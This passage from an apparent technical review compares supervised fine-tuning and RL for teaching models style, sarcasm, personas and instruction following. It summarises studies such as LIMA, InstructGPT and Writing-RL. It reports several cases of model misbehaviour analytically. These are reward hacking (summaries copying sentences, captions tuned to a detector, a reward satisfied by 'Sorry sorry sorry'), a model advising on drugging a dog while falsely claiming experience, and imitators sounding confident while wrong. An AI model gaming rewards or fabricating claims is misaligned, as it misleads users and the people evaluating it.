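Nearly all the writers had a master's degree in creative writing or were studying for one, mostly at leading American programmes. Each writer chose an author, such as Han Kang or Sally Rooney, and received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of one further passage. The writer then turned that summary into a passage of at most 450 words in the author's voice. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per text. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, were given the same instructions.

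The researchers also used SFT to train a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarize each passage. Each prompt contained a summary and an instruction to write it up in the author's voice, and the response was the original passage. This saves a lot of work because the responses already exist and a model only has to generate the prompts from them. The researchers excluded the passage that the test would use.

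The 28 writers and the lay readers then judged the results without knowing which texts came from a model. No writer judged their own work. For quality, they picked the better written of two texts. For fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the text closer to it in style and voice. This table, from the 2026 paper, shows how often the majority preferred the model's text.

| Model's text | Judged on | Experts | Lay readers |
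|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted | Fidelity | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| After SFT | Quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| After SFT | Fidelity | 81.1% | 80.0% |

By majority vote, experts preferred the human text on quality in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the model's text in 62.2% after SFT. Majority voting exaggerates the reversal. When each expert's judgement is counted separately, the model's share rises from 27% to 58%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe an "8-fold preference" for the model on fidelity after SFT, but their calculation counts both texts in each pair, which squares the odds. Experts chose the model's text 74% of the time.

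The prompted figures are averages across three models, but only GPT-4o was fine-tuned on examples. GPT-4o's own figures rose from 19% with prompting to 58% with fine-tuning for quality, and from 32% to 74% for fidelity. However, its prompted texts covered all 50 authors, not just the 30 covered by its fine-tuned texts.

All these percentages depend on very few texts. Each trained model contributed one, so thousands of judgements concern just 30 pieces of writing, and one unusually good or bad sample could decide the result for an author. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the trained models' texts before anyone judged them, and the researchers generated a text again if it omitted required content or copied the original. The papers describe no such clean-up for the human texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that the human writers may not have been especially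 good mimics. Today's models may also need less training to avoid the faults of a prompted GPT-4o.

Neither paper trained a model with RL. The experiment shows that SFT can beat prompting, and can beat skilled writers at short imitations, but not whether RL would have done better. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train imitations of Austen and Twain, but no human readers rated the results, so they don't answer that question either.

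### Style fidelity and quality

In one example, Gemini was prompted to imitate a Junot Díaz story about a man whose fiancée discovers his affairs. Its narrator clings to memories "like a life raft in a sea of your own making". Three experts all preferred a human version, and one complained about Gemini's overwrought metaphors. After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote the scene in a wry mixture of English and Spanish slang, and all three experts preferred it to the same human version.

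Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% (one of 30) of those written after SFT. Among the prompted texts, experts tended to like a text less the more machine-like Pangram rated it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, leaving most of it unexplained, and for almost none after SFT. SFT seems to have taught the model the author's style and removed much of its default style.

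SFT also weakened the correlation between experts' judgements of fidelity and quality, from 0.64 for prompted texts to 0.39. For lay readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that obvious machine prose had made experts judge both more harshly, and that without it they could judge fidelity and quality separately.

Readers' judgments of fidelity and quality differed widely for some authors. Readers preferred the model's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro to the human versions 94% of the time for fidelity but only 49% for quality. For Tulathimutte, they preferred the model's version 18% of the time for fidelity and 56% for quality. A faithful imitation can lose votes because of the trait it imitates. One lay reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The sarcasm developer should therefore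 ask readers separately whether a reply is dry and whether they would want to receive it.

### How many examples are enough?

Chakrabarty and colleagues used training sets of 0.89 million to 10.9 million tokens per author and found no detectable relationship between size and success. Because the study covered only 30 authors, it could easily have missed one. For fidelity, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of each extra million tokens is from a loss of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 3.7. Across the full range of sizes, that is consistent with anything from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 37.

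The training sets also differed in author as well as size, and some voices are harder to copy than others. Tulathimutte's set was the smallest, and his was the only style that readers thought the human writers had captured better than the model did. Training on a tenth, a half and then all of one author's books would isolate the effect of size better. Even Tulathimutte's set consisted of two whole books, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well imitation would work for a developer with a few hundred replies.

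SFT cost between $22 and $273 per author, with a median of $78, plus $3 to generate 100,000 words. At the study's rates, the human writers would have charged $25,000 for that many words. The comparison leaves out the editing needed to turn short passages into a book and the cost of the examples, which the authors had spent years writing. No such body of work exists for an assistant that is drily sarcastic about spreadsheet formulas, so writing the examples would probably cost its developer far more than the training.

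Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that a small set of examples is enough. In *LIMA*, they ran SFT on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model with only 1,000 examples and no RL. They proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people.

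"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used varied prompts but kept the responses uniform in style. Most examples came from the websites Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers took only highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and discarded any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They wrote another 200 responses in a consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

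People compared the resulting model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and preferred GPT-4's the other 57%. They judged its responses at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 had been trained with RL from human feedback, but it started from a different pretrained model, so this result doesn't show that SFT is better. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because it started from the same pretrained model. It was trained on 52,000 examples, but people still tended to prefer the model trained on 1,000.

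Zhou and colleagues then varied the training data for a smaller model, with GPT-3.5 grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Removing the quality and style filters lowered the score by half a point, while using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve it. In another test, they added 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges used to train the large model, and its failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. That test covered only ten conversations, but the change is too large to be due to chance.

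Zhou and colleagues also found that the SFT loss can be a poor guide to when to stop training. As training went on, their model predicted held-out answers less well, which is normally a reason to stop, but the quality of its own responses kept improving. They therefore chose the final version by reading answers to 50 prompts. A developer training a model for dry humour would also need to read its responses to choose the final version.

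Later results support the view that more examples aren't automatically better. When Zhang and colleagues tripled the number of responses per question, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on coding and mathematics fell from 36.8% to 31.7%. Their selection rule, which keeps the responses to which the model already assigns the highest probability, raised the score to 41.5%. The 2023 work didn't account for how well the examples fit the model, and nobody has shown that this fit matters for style.

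The claim that 1,000 examples are enough has held up less well for general assistants, and Tülu 3 used about a million. A small dataset can teach a model a style, but it may not cover the situations where that style has to change. Zhou and colleagues noted that their model was less robust than commercial products. Its training data included only 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, and it responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. When a user described a plan to drug a neighbour's dog, the model gave advice on Benadryl, including a claim that it had used the drug on dogs before.

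### Copying another model's manner

The sarcasm developer could have a stronger model write the examples instead of hiring comedy writers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested a general version of this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT's responses, many from conversations users had posted online, and used them to run SFT on open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

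On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the imitators scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. Yet crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitator both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while the imitator's was entirely wrong. Raters without expertise could easily miss the errors because the imitator's answer sounded authoritative.

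Training on more imitation data barely raised the ratings, but using a larger base model did raise them. The imitation models quickly learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure without acquiring the knowledge behind them. They also picked up its way of handling safety and toxicity, which a developer may or may not want.

SFT can also improve content when the examples concentrate on a narrow task. In another experiment in the same paper, Gudibande and colleagues generated about 6,000 factual questions and answers with ChatGPT. Training a model on these alone brought its accuracy on similar questions close to ChatGPT's. This is evidence against the idea that SFT teaches only style, which the previous result seems to support. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the knowledge gap in 2023 is weak evidence about current models, but raters may still mistake a confident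 manner for a correct answer.

Training a small model on sarcastic examples could teach it to invent facts, because a good dry remark often depends on one. The joke about Australia building a third city works because Canberra was built as the capital. A small model trained on a thousand such remarks could learn to end an answer about a capital with a knowing aside about its history, and then invent the history for a country it knows less well. One precaution is to have the small model answer each question plainly, check the answer, and ask the stronger model to change only the tone. The examples would then be less likely to rely on knowledge the small model lacks.

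### Examples for a sarcastic assistant

None of these experiments trained a sarcastic assistant, but they suggest that its examples would need a consistent style. If three comedy writers supplied the replies, one deadpan, one fond of puns and one vicious, SFT would reproduce the mixture. If one reply in ten were vicious and nothing in the prompt predicted which, a user who received ten replies would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one vicious reply. If the vicious writer had answered most of the questions from beginners, the model could learn to be vicious to beginners.

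The developer could have one editor rewrite every example in a single voice, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues did. Or it could label each example with its style, much as the fiction prompts named the author. The model can then learn the styles separately, and the developer can ask for dry humour. But the label would have to stay in the prompt, so dry humour wouldn't be the model's default.

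A model can have a consistently sarcastic style without joking in every reply. If all the training examples are sarcastic, the model has no example of how to reply when a user's grandfather is dying. The dataset needs plain, kind replies to such messages, and the messages must vary enough for the model to recognize a sad one that doesn't mention death.

A developer who wanted a sarcastic model could find plenty of examples on Reddit, but they would come with wrong answers and jokes at other users' expense. When Zhou and colleagues looked for helpful answers there, they found that witty and sarcastic comments often got more votes than informative ones. They had to pick their Reddit examples by hand, and they used questions from the AskReddit forum only for testing, because the top answers weren't reliable.

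The Díaz imitation shows that tone and content can be hard to separate. Besides the slang that the experts admired, the model used a racial slur that appears in neither the original passage nor the human version. It also gave the narrator a poisoned liver and nights at a clinic, which the original doesn't mention. Readers of a literary imitation may accept both the slur and the added details as part of the voice. If an assistant made similar additions, a word filter could catch the slur, but only someone who knew the facts would notice the invented details.

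## Does training on judged responses beat imitation for tone and sarcasm?

Nobody seems to have published a fair test of the two methods on sarcasm. For general writing quality, RL has improved models already trained with SFT, and human readers noticed the difference. For jokes and personality traits, training on comparisons did no better than SFT, but those studies used fixed sets of responses rather than new ones sampled from the model during training.

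### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether RL is worth the trouble, the developer of the sarcastic assistant could train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with SFT and the other with RL. Using the same starting model matters because some models are drier than others before either kind of training. Matching the budgets is harder, since SFT money goes mainly to writing examples and RL money to computing and judging. The simplest rule is to give each method the same total budget and let the developer tune both.

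Even then, the RL copy is trained using the judge's scores on thousands of responses, while the SFT copy is trained only on what the comedy writers produced. If the RL copy wins, the reason may be this extra information rather than RL itself. Training a third copy by SFT on its own best responses, as picked by the same judge, would test this. If the RL copy beats the third copy too, the judge's information alone can't explain the result.

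Many developers will run SFT first anyway and want to know what RL adds. They should compare the RL model with one that had an equal amount of further SFT. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that the RL model is better only because it trained for longer.

The final verdict should come from people who supplied none of the training labels and don't know which model wrote which reply, not from the judge used in training. If readers truly prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons will usually reveal the preference, but it takes about 800 if the true figure is 55%. Repeating the training also helps, because two RL runs with the same settings can produce quite different models.

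The fifty-author experiment used expert readers but included no RL model, KARMA included no model trained by imitation, and no human readers evaluated the GRPO imitations of Austen and Twain.

### Cheerful and vivid fiction

People often cite an early study of style as evidence for RL. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that had been further trained on books. They trained it to continue short book excerpts for 24 tokens, with "positive and happy" continuations as the goal in one experiment and "vividly descriptive" ones in another.

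Labelers saw four continuations of each excerpt, all generated by the model before RL, and picked the best. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, using a four-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and then used PPO to train the policy on two million continuations. The labelers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

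This table shows how often people preferred the RL model trained with 5,000 choices. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts, with three labelers voting on each.

| Compared with | Happy | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before RL | 88% | 86% |
| RL with a review classifier as the reward | 77% | not tested |
| RL with 20,000 human choices | 48% | 47% |
| RL with new choices collected during training | 50% | 48% |

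The 77% comes from a comparison between two RL models. The paper's introduction describes the losing model as "fine-tuning to a supervised sentiment network", which sounds like SFT, but its reward came from a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The result shows that 5,000 human choices made a better reward for happy fiction than the product-review classifier did. It doesn't compare RL with imitation. The figures in the first row don't either, because their baseline was the model before RL, which had learned from books in general and not from happy or vivid passages. Almost any training towards the target style would probably have beaten it.

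Ziegler and colleagues could have tested imitation with the data they had, by using the winning continuation from each of the 5,000 choices for SFT. This would probably have changed the model less than RL did. Choosing the best of four samples shifts a model's distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 0.6, whereas the RL models moved by about 6 for vivid text and 10 for happy text. A shift of 10 would require training on the best of at least 60,000 samples, far more than a labeler could read.

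Training for happiness also changed what happened in the stories. In one excerpt, three characters approach a constable at the counter of a police station. A police officer smiles in all three of the RL model's continuations printed in the paper, while none of the original model's three mentions a smile. The labelers had asked for happiness, and a model can add that through events as easily as through tone.

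The study did include SFT baselines for a different task, summarization. Labelers preferred the RL model's summaries to those of an SFT model 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 80% for news articles. But they also preferred the RL summaries to human-written ones, 96% and 84% of the time. The RL models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences to check accuracy quickly, so the reward model learned to favour copying.

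Labelers from the same pool judged the happy and vivid continuations in both training and evaluation, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". Such an evaluation can show that a model has learned to please its labelers, but not that it would please other readers. The labelers also often disagreed. Two of them picked the same happy continuation out of four 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time.

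### Sarcastic captions

In *ViSP*, Wang, Wu and Yin (2025) trained a model to write sarcastic captions for images. They believe they were the first to use PPO to generate sarcasm. Their dataset has 4,970 image posts, each with a human-written sarcastic caption and a note of the sarcasm's target. The model was BART, which is older and much smaller than the models used in today's assistants.

Training combined imitation of the human captions with PPO, which rewarded the model when a sarcasm detector called DIP gave the model's captions a high score. DIP looks for a mismatch between an image and its caption. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of PPO with two standard metrics, on a scale from 0 to 100.

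| Training | BLEU-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 19.95 | 16.73 |
| Imitation and PPO | 22.92 | 16.92 |

Both metrics compare the model's caption with the human one. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of the model's words that also appear in the human caption. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word, and gives more weight to how much of the human caption the model covers.

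Word overlap is a poor measure of sarcasm. Suppose an image shows a traffic jam and the human caption is "So glad I left early". The caption "So sad I left early" would match four of the five words and score 80 on BLEU-1, although the sarcasm is gone. "Nothing beats a morning of brake lights" is sarcastic but would score zero. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a study of jokes, leaves out such metrics because humour is subjective and one prompt has many good answers. Word overlap also makes the sarcasm paper's comparison with larger language models hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored only 5 on BLEU-1, but its captions may have been sarcastic in different words.

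PPO's gain on these metrics may not be reliable. In a separate test of which inputs to use, the paper reports a BLEU-1 of 21.32 and a METEOR of 18.44 for what appears to be the same imitation-only set-up. Against those figures, PPO would raise BLEU-1 by 1.6 instead of 3.0 and lower METEOR by 1.5. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of either difference is due to chance.

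Wang and colleagues also measured sarcasm directly, but they did so with DIP, the detector they had already used to build the dataset and train the model. They had removed human captions with a DIP score below 0.5, used the score as the reward, and picked the highest-scoring of five captions for each test image. The chosen captions had an average DIP score of 0.898, compared with 0.770 for the human ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's sarcasm is of higher quality than the dataset's. But training on a detector's score and then selecting by it will raise that score whether or not anyone would find the captions more sarcastic. The paper gives no DIP score for the imitation-only model and no human ratings.

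A second measure, "factual incongruity", rose from 0.739 to 0.768. It is 1 minus the similarity between image and caption, as estimated by another model. Sarcastic captions often clash with their images, but an irrelevant caption, such as one about brake lights under a picture of a cake, would also score well.

The KL penalty gave little protection against drift towards DIP's preferences. Its reference model was a running average of the policy's recent weights, so it moved with the policy. The penalty therefore restrained sudden changes, but slow ones could accumulate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor detector could bias the model and that PPO often made training unstable.

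Picking the best of five captions raised METEOR by 0.90, from 16.89 to 17.79, whereas adding PPO had raised it by 0.19. These are small changes on a weak metric, but they suggest a simpler alternative to RL. A developer with a good judge can have the model write several replies and send the user the best one. The drawback is that the model has to write several replies every time.

### Personality traits and personas

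In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared SFT with DPO for personality, using the same data for both. They worked with the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each of 10,000 social situations, they generated one reply high in each trait and one low in it, for a total of 100,000 replies. To make the replies sound like real people, they guided the generation with models trained on about 850,000 Facebook posts, each labeled with its author's trait scores.

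Training on these replies with either SFT or DPO changed the models' scores on two personality questionnaires more than prompting did, with no substantial difference between SFT and DPO.

The questionnaires are the weak point because they record how a model describes itself, and a model can rate itself as considerate and still write curt replies. Maiya and colleagues cite evidence that such self-reports only weakly match how people perceive an assistant's personality. The models trained with SFT and DPO may therefore write differently even though they tied on the questionnaires.

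Maiya and colleagues trained models to adopt the eleven personas, including the sarcastic one, and tested what those models wrote. They first used DPO on a larger model's in-character replies, then SFT on the trained model's own reflections and conversations with itself. They compared the result with a system prompt and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal state to push it towards a persona.

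One test added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts, and a classifier tried to identify the model's persona from each reply. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona well in two of the three base models but poorly in Qwen. The models trained in both stages stayed in character most reliably on average.

In another test, the original model answered first in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". This is difficult because the first answer gives the trained model an example of the wrong style. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for these second replies.

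| Base model | After DPO | After DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues also had a language model compare replies for coherence, and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. This table shows how often the language model chose the reply from the model trained in both stages.

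| Base model | Against DPO only | Against a system prompt | Against steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 57% | 82% |

The SFT stage improved on the DPO stage in every case, but these results don't establish that imitation works better. The SFT stage added about eight million tokens of training to the six million used for DPO, and no control model received the same amount of extra DPO. No model was trained only by SFT on the larger model's replies, so the results also don't show whether DPO was needed. The DPO stage was itself partly imitation, because its loss included a small SFT term for the preferred replies.

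The study also did not use RL in the sense of scoring new responses sampled from the model during training. No judge compared the replies in the DPO pairs, because the larger model's reply always counted as better.

The coherence judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that had written the preferred replies for DPO. If it favours text like its own, the trained models would have an advantage over prompting and steering, but it is less clear why the two-stage models would have one over the DPO models. Maiya and colleagues say that human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings.

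The persona classifier measures whether a reply sounds sarcastic, but not whether it is funny or kind. In one of the paper's examples, the sarcastic model was asked for its favourite thing to talk about with humans. After DPO, it joked about people who find their cat cute when it wakes them at 4 a.m. After the second stage, it wrote more than twice as much and answered, "Probably watching you try to figure out whether I'm truly enjoying myself". Maiya and colleagues consider the later reply better because it responds to the question. But its joke is about the user rather than people in general. A single example can't show that the second stage makes the model meaner, but the developer who has promised "never cruel" would want to check. The classifier wouldn't help with that, because it would score both replies as equally in character.

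### Jokes

Ajayi and Mitra's study of jokes is newer and better matched. Two larger models, Kimi-K2 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. They used six comic personas, including a Cynic who specializes in "biting sarcasm". Llama 3.3 70B then compared the jokes for each prompt in pairs and ranked them.

All the training used this one pool of jokes. A model with seven billion parameters first went through SFT on the ten best jokes for each prompt. Ajayi and Mitra then continued training this SFT model in two separate ways:

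- **DPO** used 6,000 pairs, each with one of the five best jokes for a prompt and one of the five worst.
- **Offline GRPO** used all 24 jokes per prompt and gave each a weight based on its rank. The model wrote no new jokes during training, so despite its name this is closer to weighted SFT than to RL.

They tested the models on 400 new prompts of eight kinds, such as everyday situations, abstract concepts and news headlines. Judges compared the jokes in pairs, and the results were used to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. With Llama as the judge, the SFT model scored 1128, the DPO model 1124 and the offline GRPO model 1071. At those ratings, SFT should beat DPO 50.6% of the time and offline GRPO 58% of the time. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the judge, SFT scored 1132 and DPO 1138, so SFT and DPO were effectively tied under both judges.

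Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference training adds little once the SFT data are good enough. But their SFT model was already learning from the judge, because it was trained only on the jokes that Llama had ranked highest. In this it resembles the third copy in the fair test. DPO then used Llama's rankings of the same jokes, so there may have been little left to learn. The pairs were also rather easy, since after SFT on the ten best jokes the model may rarely have written anything like the five worst. Pairs of the SFT model's own jokes would have better tested what comparisons can add.

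Ajayi and Mitra attribute offline GRPO's poor result to skewed scores, which left most jokes below their group's average and gave the training more to penalize than to reinforce. A simpler explanation may be that the model was imitating, at least a little, the 14 jokes per prompt that the first SFT stage had left out. This would follow from their description of the method as SFT with exponential weights, which are small for bad jokes but never negative.

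The human check was too small to settle any of this. Three volunteers judged 60 pairs, divided among twelve kinds of comparison, and agreed with one another on about a third of them. Llama's verdicts matched the human consensus 58% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra consider this well above chance, but with at most 60 pairs it is hard to distinguish from guessing between two jokes. The Qwen judge is only partly independent, because the trained model and one of the joke-writing models are also Qwen models.

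Llama also labeled 85% of the winning jokes absurd, 17% sarcastic and 12% deadpan. Without the same figures for losing jokes, we can't tell whether it ranked deadpan jokes lower or was given very few of them. Either way, most of the winning jokes were not the kind the sarcasm developer wants.

Ajayi and Mitra gave their SFT model more SFT on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. At that gap, the retrained model would win about 8% of comparisons with the original. They suggest that stand-up jokes depend on live delivery and lose their effect as text. If the sarcasm developer hires comedians, it would be safer to have them write new replies to users than to train on their old material.

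A much larger set of human judgements has not solved the problem either. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) gathered over 250 million ratings of 2.2 million entries to *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon caption contest. They found that both RLHF and DPO had clear limitations in writing captions. The 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude wrote captions that were less funny than those of the best human contestants.

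### Writing quality

The clearest gain from RL after SFT comes from long-form writing. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) further trained several models with RL after they had been through SFT on writing tasks. The roughly 3,000 prompts covered fiction, business, law and other subjects, so the study is about general writing quality, not tone.

During RL, a language model called Qwen-Plus compared each of the policy's responses with a reference response to the same prompt. The policy's response scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each prompt had several references, ranging from an earlier response by the policy up to the best one by a stronger model. After the policy beat a reference, its next response to that prompt was compared with the next better reference. The policy's response always came second in the comparison, so any bias towards the first response would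 count against the policy.

Lei and colleagues ran the right control, which the other studies lack. They gave the same SFT models more SFT on the best reference responses to the RL prompts. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three writing benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 69.9 | 65.4 |
| SFT | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best references | 82.0 | 84.1 |
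| SFT, then RL | 84.5 | 87.3 |

More SFT didn't improve scores, while RL added two to three points. Doubling the original SFT data for Qwen from 12,000 to 24,000 examples didn't help either. Replacing PPO with GRPO left Qwen's average unchanged to one decimal place. The first round of SFT still produced most of the total improvement, about 12 of the 15 points for Qwen and 19 of the 22 for Llama.

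The gain depended heavily on how the judge's verdicts were turned into rewards. In tests of the Qwen model on one benchmark, SFT alone scored 83.7. RL reached 84.5 with a judge that rated each response by itself and 87.0 with one that compared responses. When the policy's responses were compared with the best available reference from the start, it scored 82.5, lower than before RL. Lei and colleagues explain that the policy won too rarely to learn much.

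The evaluation was reasonably independent. The benchmarks used different judges from the one in training, although WritingBench's judge was also used to help choose the training prompts and rank the references. On the creative-writing benchmark, whose judge had no such role, RL with PPO raised Qwen's score by 3 points and Llama's by 5. On the third benchmark, the gains were only 0.5 and 1.4. Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the training judge gave nearly the same average score.

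People also chose the RL models' responses more often than those of the best SFT competitors on 100 writing instructions. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. *Rewarding Creativity* provides stronger evidence from human judgments that RL after SFT helps, but it had no control model with extra SFT.

The RL and SFT budgets were not equal. One RL run took 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $54 in judge fees. Preparing the references took another 76 GPU-hours and cost $609, but the control model used the references too. A larger SFT budget spent in the same way would probably not have closed the gap, since neither more examples nor better ones had improved the SFT models.

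Lei and colleagues found that RL beat SFT on text by stronger models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. That text may have been a poor fit for a model with seven or eight billion parameters. They didn't try SFT on the policy's own best responses, as picked by Qwen-Plus, so we don't know from this study whether RL would beat that too.

### Why the results might differ

Judged training improved the long-form models but not the joke models. One explanation is that the long-form policy trained on judgments of its own latest responses, while the joke model trained on a fixed pool of responses written by other models. *DeepSeekMath* found a similar advantage for fresh samples in mathematics.

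Another explanation is the judge's accuracy. On 300 pairs of long-form responses, Qwen-Plus agreed with the majority of five human annotators 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the joke judge. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because most of the jokes were good and the choices between them were close. But close choices also arise in RL once SFT has made all of a model's replies decent.

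If RL's success depends mainly on the judge, the developer training a model for sarcasm can cheaply test whether RL is likely to help. After SFT, the model writes two replies to each of a few hundred prompts, and readers and the judge each pick the better reply in each pair. If the judge agrees with the readers little more than half the time, RL would mostly reinforce noise or the judge's own habits, and the money would be better spent on improving the judge or the examples.

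## Which method makes models follow instructions better?

The case for RL is strongest for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and weaker for instructions about tone. RL usually works best on a model that has already been trained with SFT. It can make responses worse, because a model can satisfy every check and still not do what the user wanted.

### A reward for each kind of instruction

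Suppose a user wants an email to a customer whose parcel is late. It should be under 50 words, contain no commas and sound apologetic. A few lines of code can count the words and look for commas, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For the tone, a language model reads the email and scores how apologetic it sounds from 0 to 1. If the reward is the average of the three, it might work out like this (the tone scores are invented):

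| Email | Length | Commas | Tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry your parcel is late. It will reach you on Friday." | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| "Your parcel is late. It will reach you on Friday." | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| "Sorry sorry sorry." | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The third email is useless, but it scores almost as high as the first because the reward doesn't measure whether the customer learns anything.

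The usual labels for the two kinds of instruction, "hard" and "soft", are not always reliable. The 25 soft constraint types in *SEIF* (2026) include an "angry and sarcastic tone", but also sentence counts, which a program can check.

### InstructGPT

The best-known early evidence for RL is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from GPT-3 in three stages:

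1. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from every pair in each ranking, so nine responses gave 36 pairs.
3. The SFT model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, and PPO reinforced those that the reward model scored highly, with a KL penalty.

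Labelers preferred the SFT models to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, and preferred the RL models, called InstructGPT, to the SFT models. They chose the largest InstructGPT model over the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3, though it struggled when a prompt contained several constraints.

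The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. If chance agreement is 50%, agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of about 0.45, only slightly higher than the kappa for readers of sarcastic tweets.

The comparison between SFT and RL was unequal. The RL models drew on both the written examples and the rankings, and training the largest one took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for SFT. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test how well SFT would have done if the same effort had gone into having the contractors write more examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which fits the later finding in mathematics that RL mostly makes existing abilities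 more reliable.

### RLSR: the same examples used both ways

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, came closer to a fair comparison by using the same 100,000 examples for SFT and for RL. In RLSR, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and an embedding model measured how similar each one was to the example. If E(y) is the list of numbers for the model's response and E(y*) the list for the example, the reward is the cosine similarity:

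reward = E(y) · E(y*) / (|E(y)| × |E(y*)|)

The reward was 1 when the embeddings of the two responses pointed in the same direction, regardless of wording. A response lost a point if it repeated a long passage. Wang and colleagues tried a small embedding model, which processed only the first 512 tokens, and one with eight billion parameters, which processed the whole response.

The experiments used three base models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, each trained separately on two datasets, Tülu and Infinity. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B trained on Infinity.

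| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Average length | IFEval | Creative writing | Style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.98% | 9.70% | 7,021 | 41.97% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| SFT | 21.01% | 19.56% | 2,164 | 50.36% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| RLSR, small embedding model | 26.34% | 22.57% | 1,785 | 55.52% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| RLSR, large embedding model | 30.36% | 34.96% | 2,269 | 57.43% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
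| SFT, then RLSR (small) | 30.73% | 22.64% | 1,576 | 54.68% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| SFT, then RLSR (large) | 31.85% | 27.56% | 1,797 | 56.35% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge each of the trained model's responses against one from a fixed competitor. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model wins. Because the judge favours longer responses, the length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

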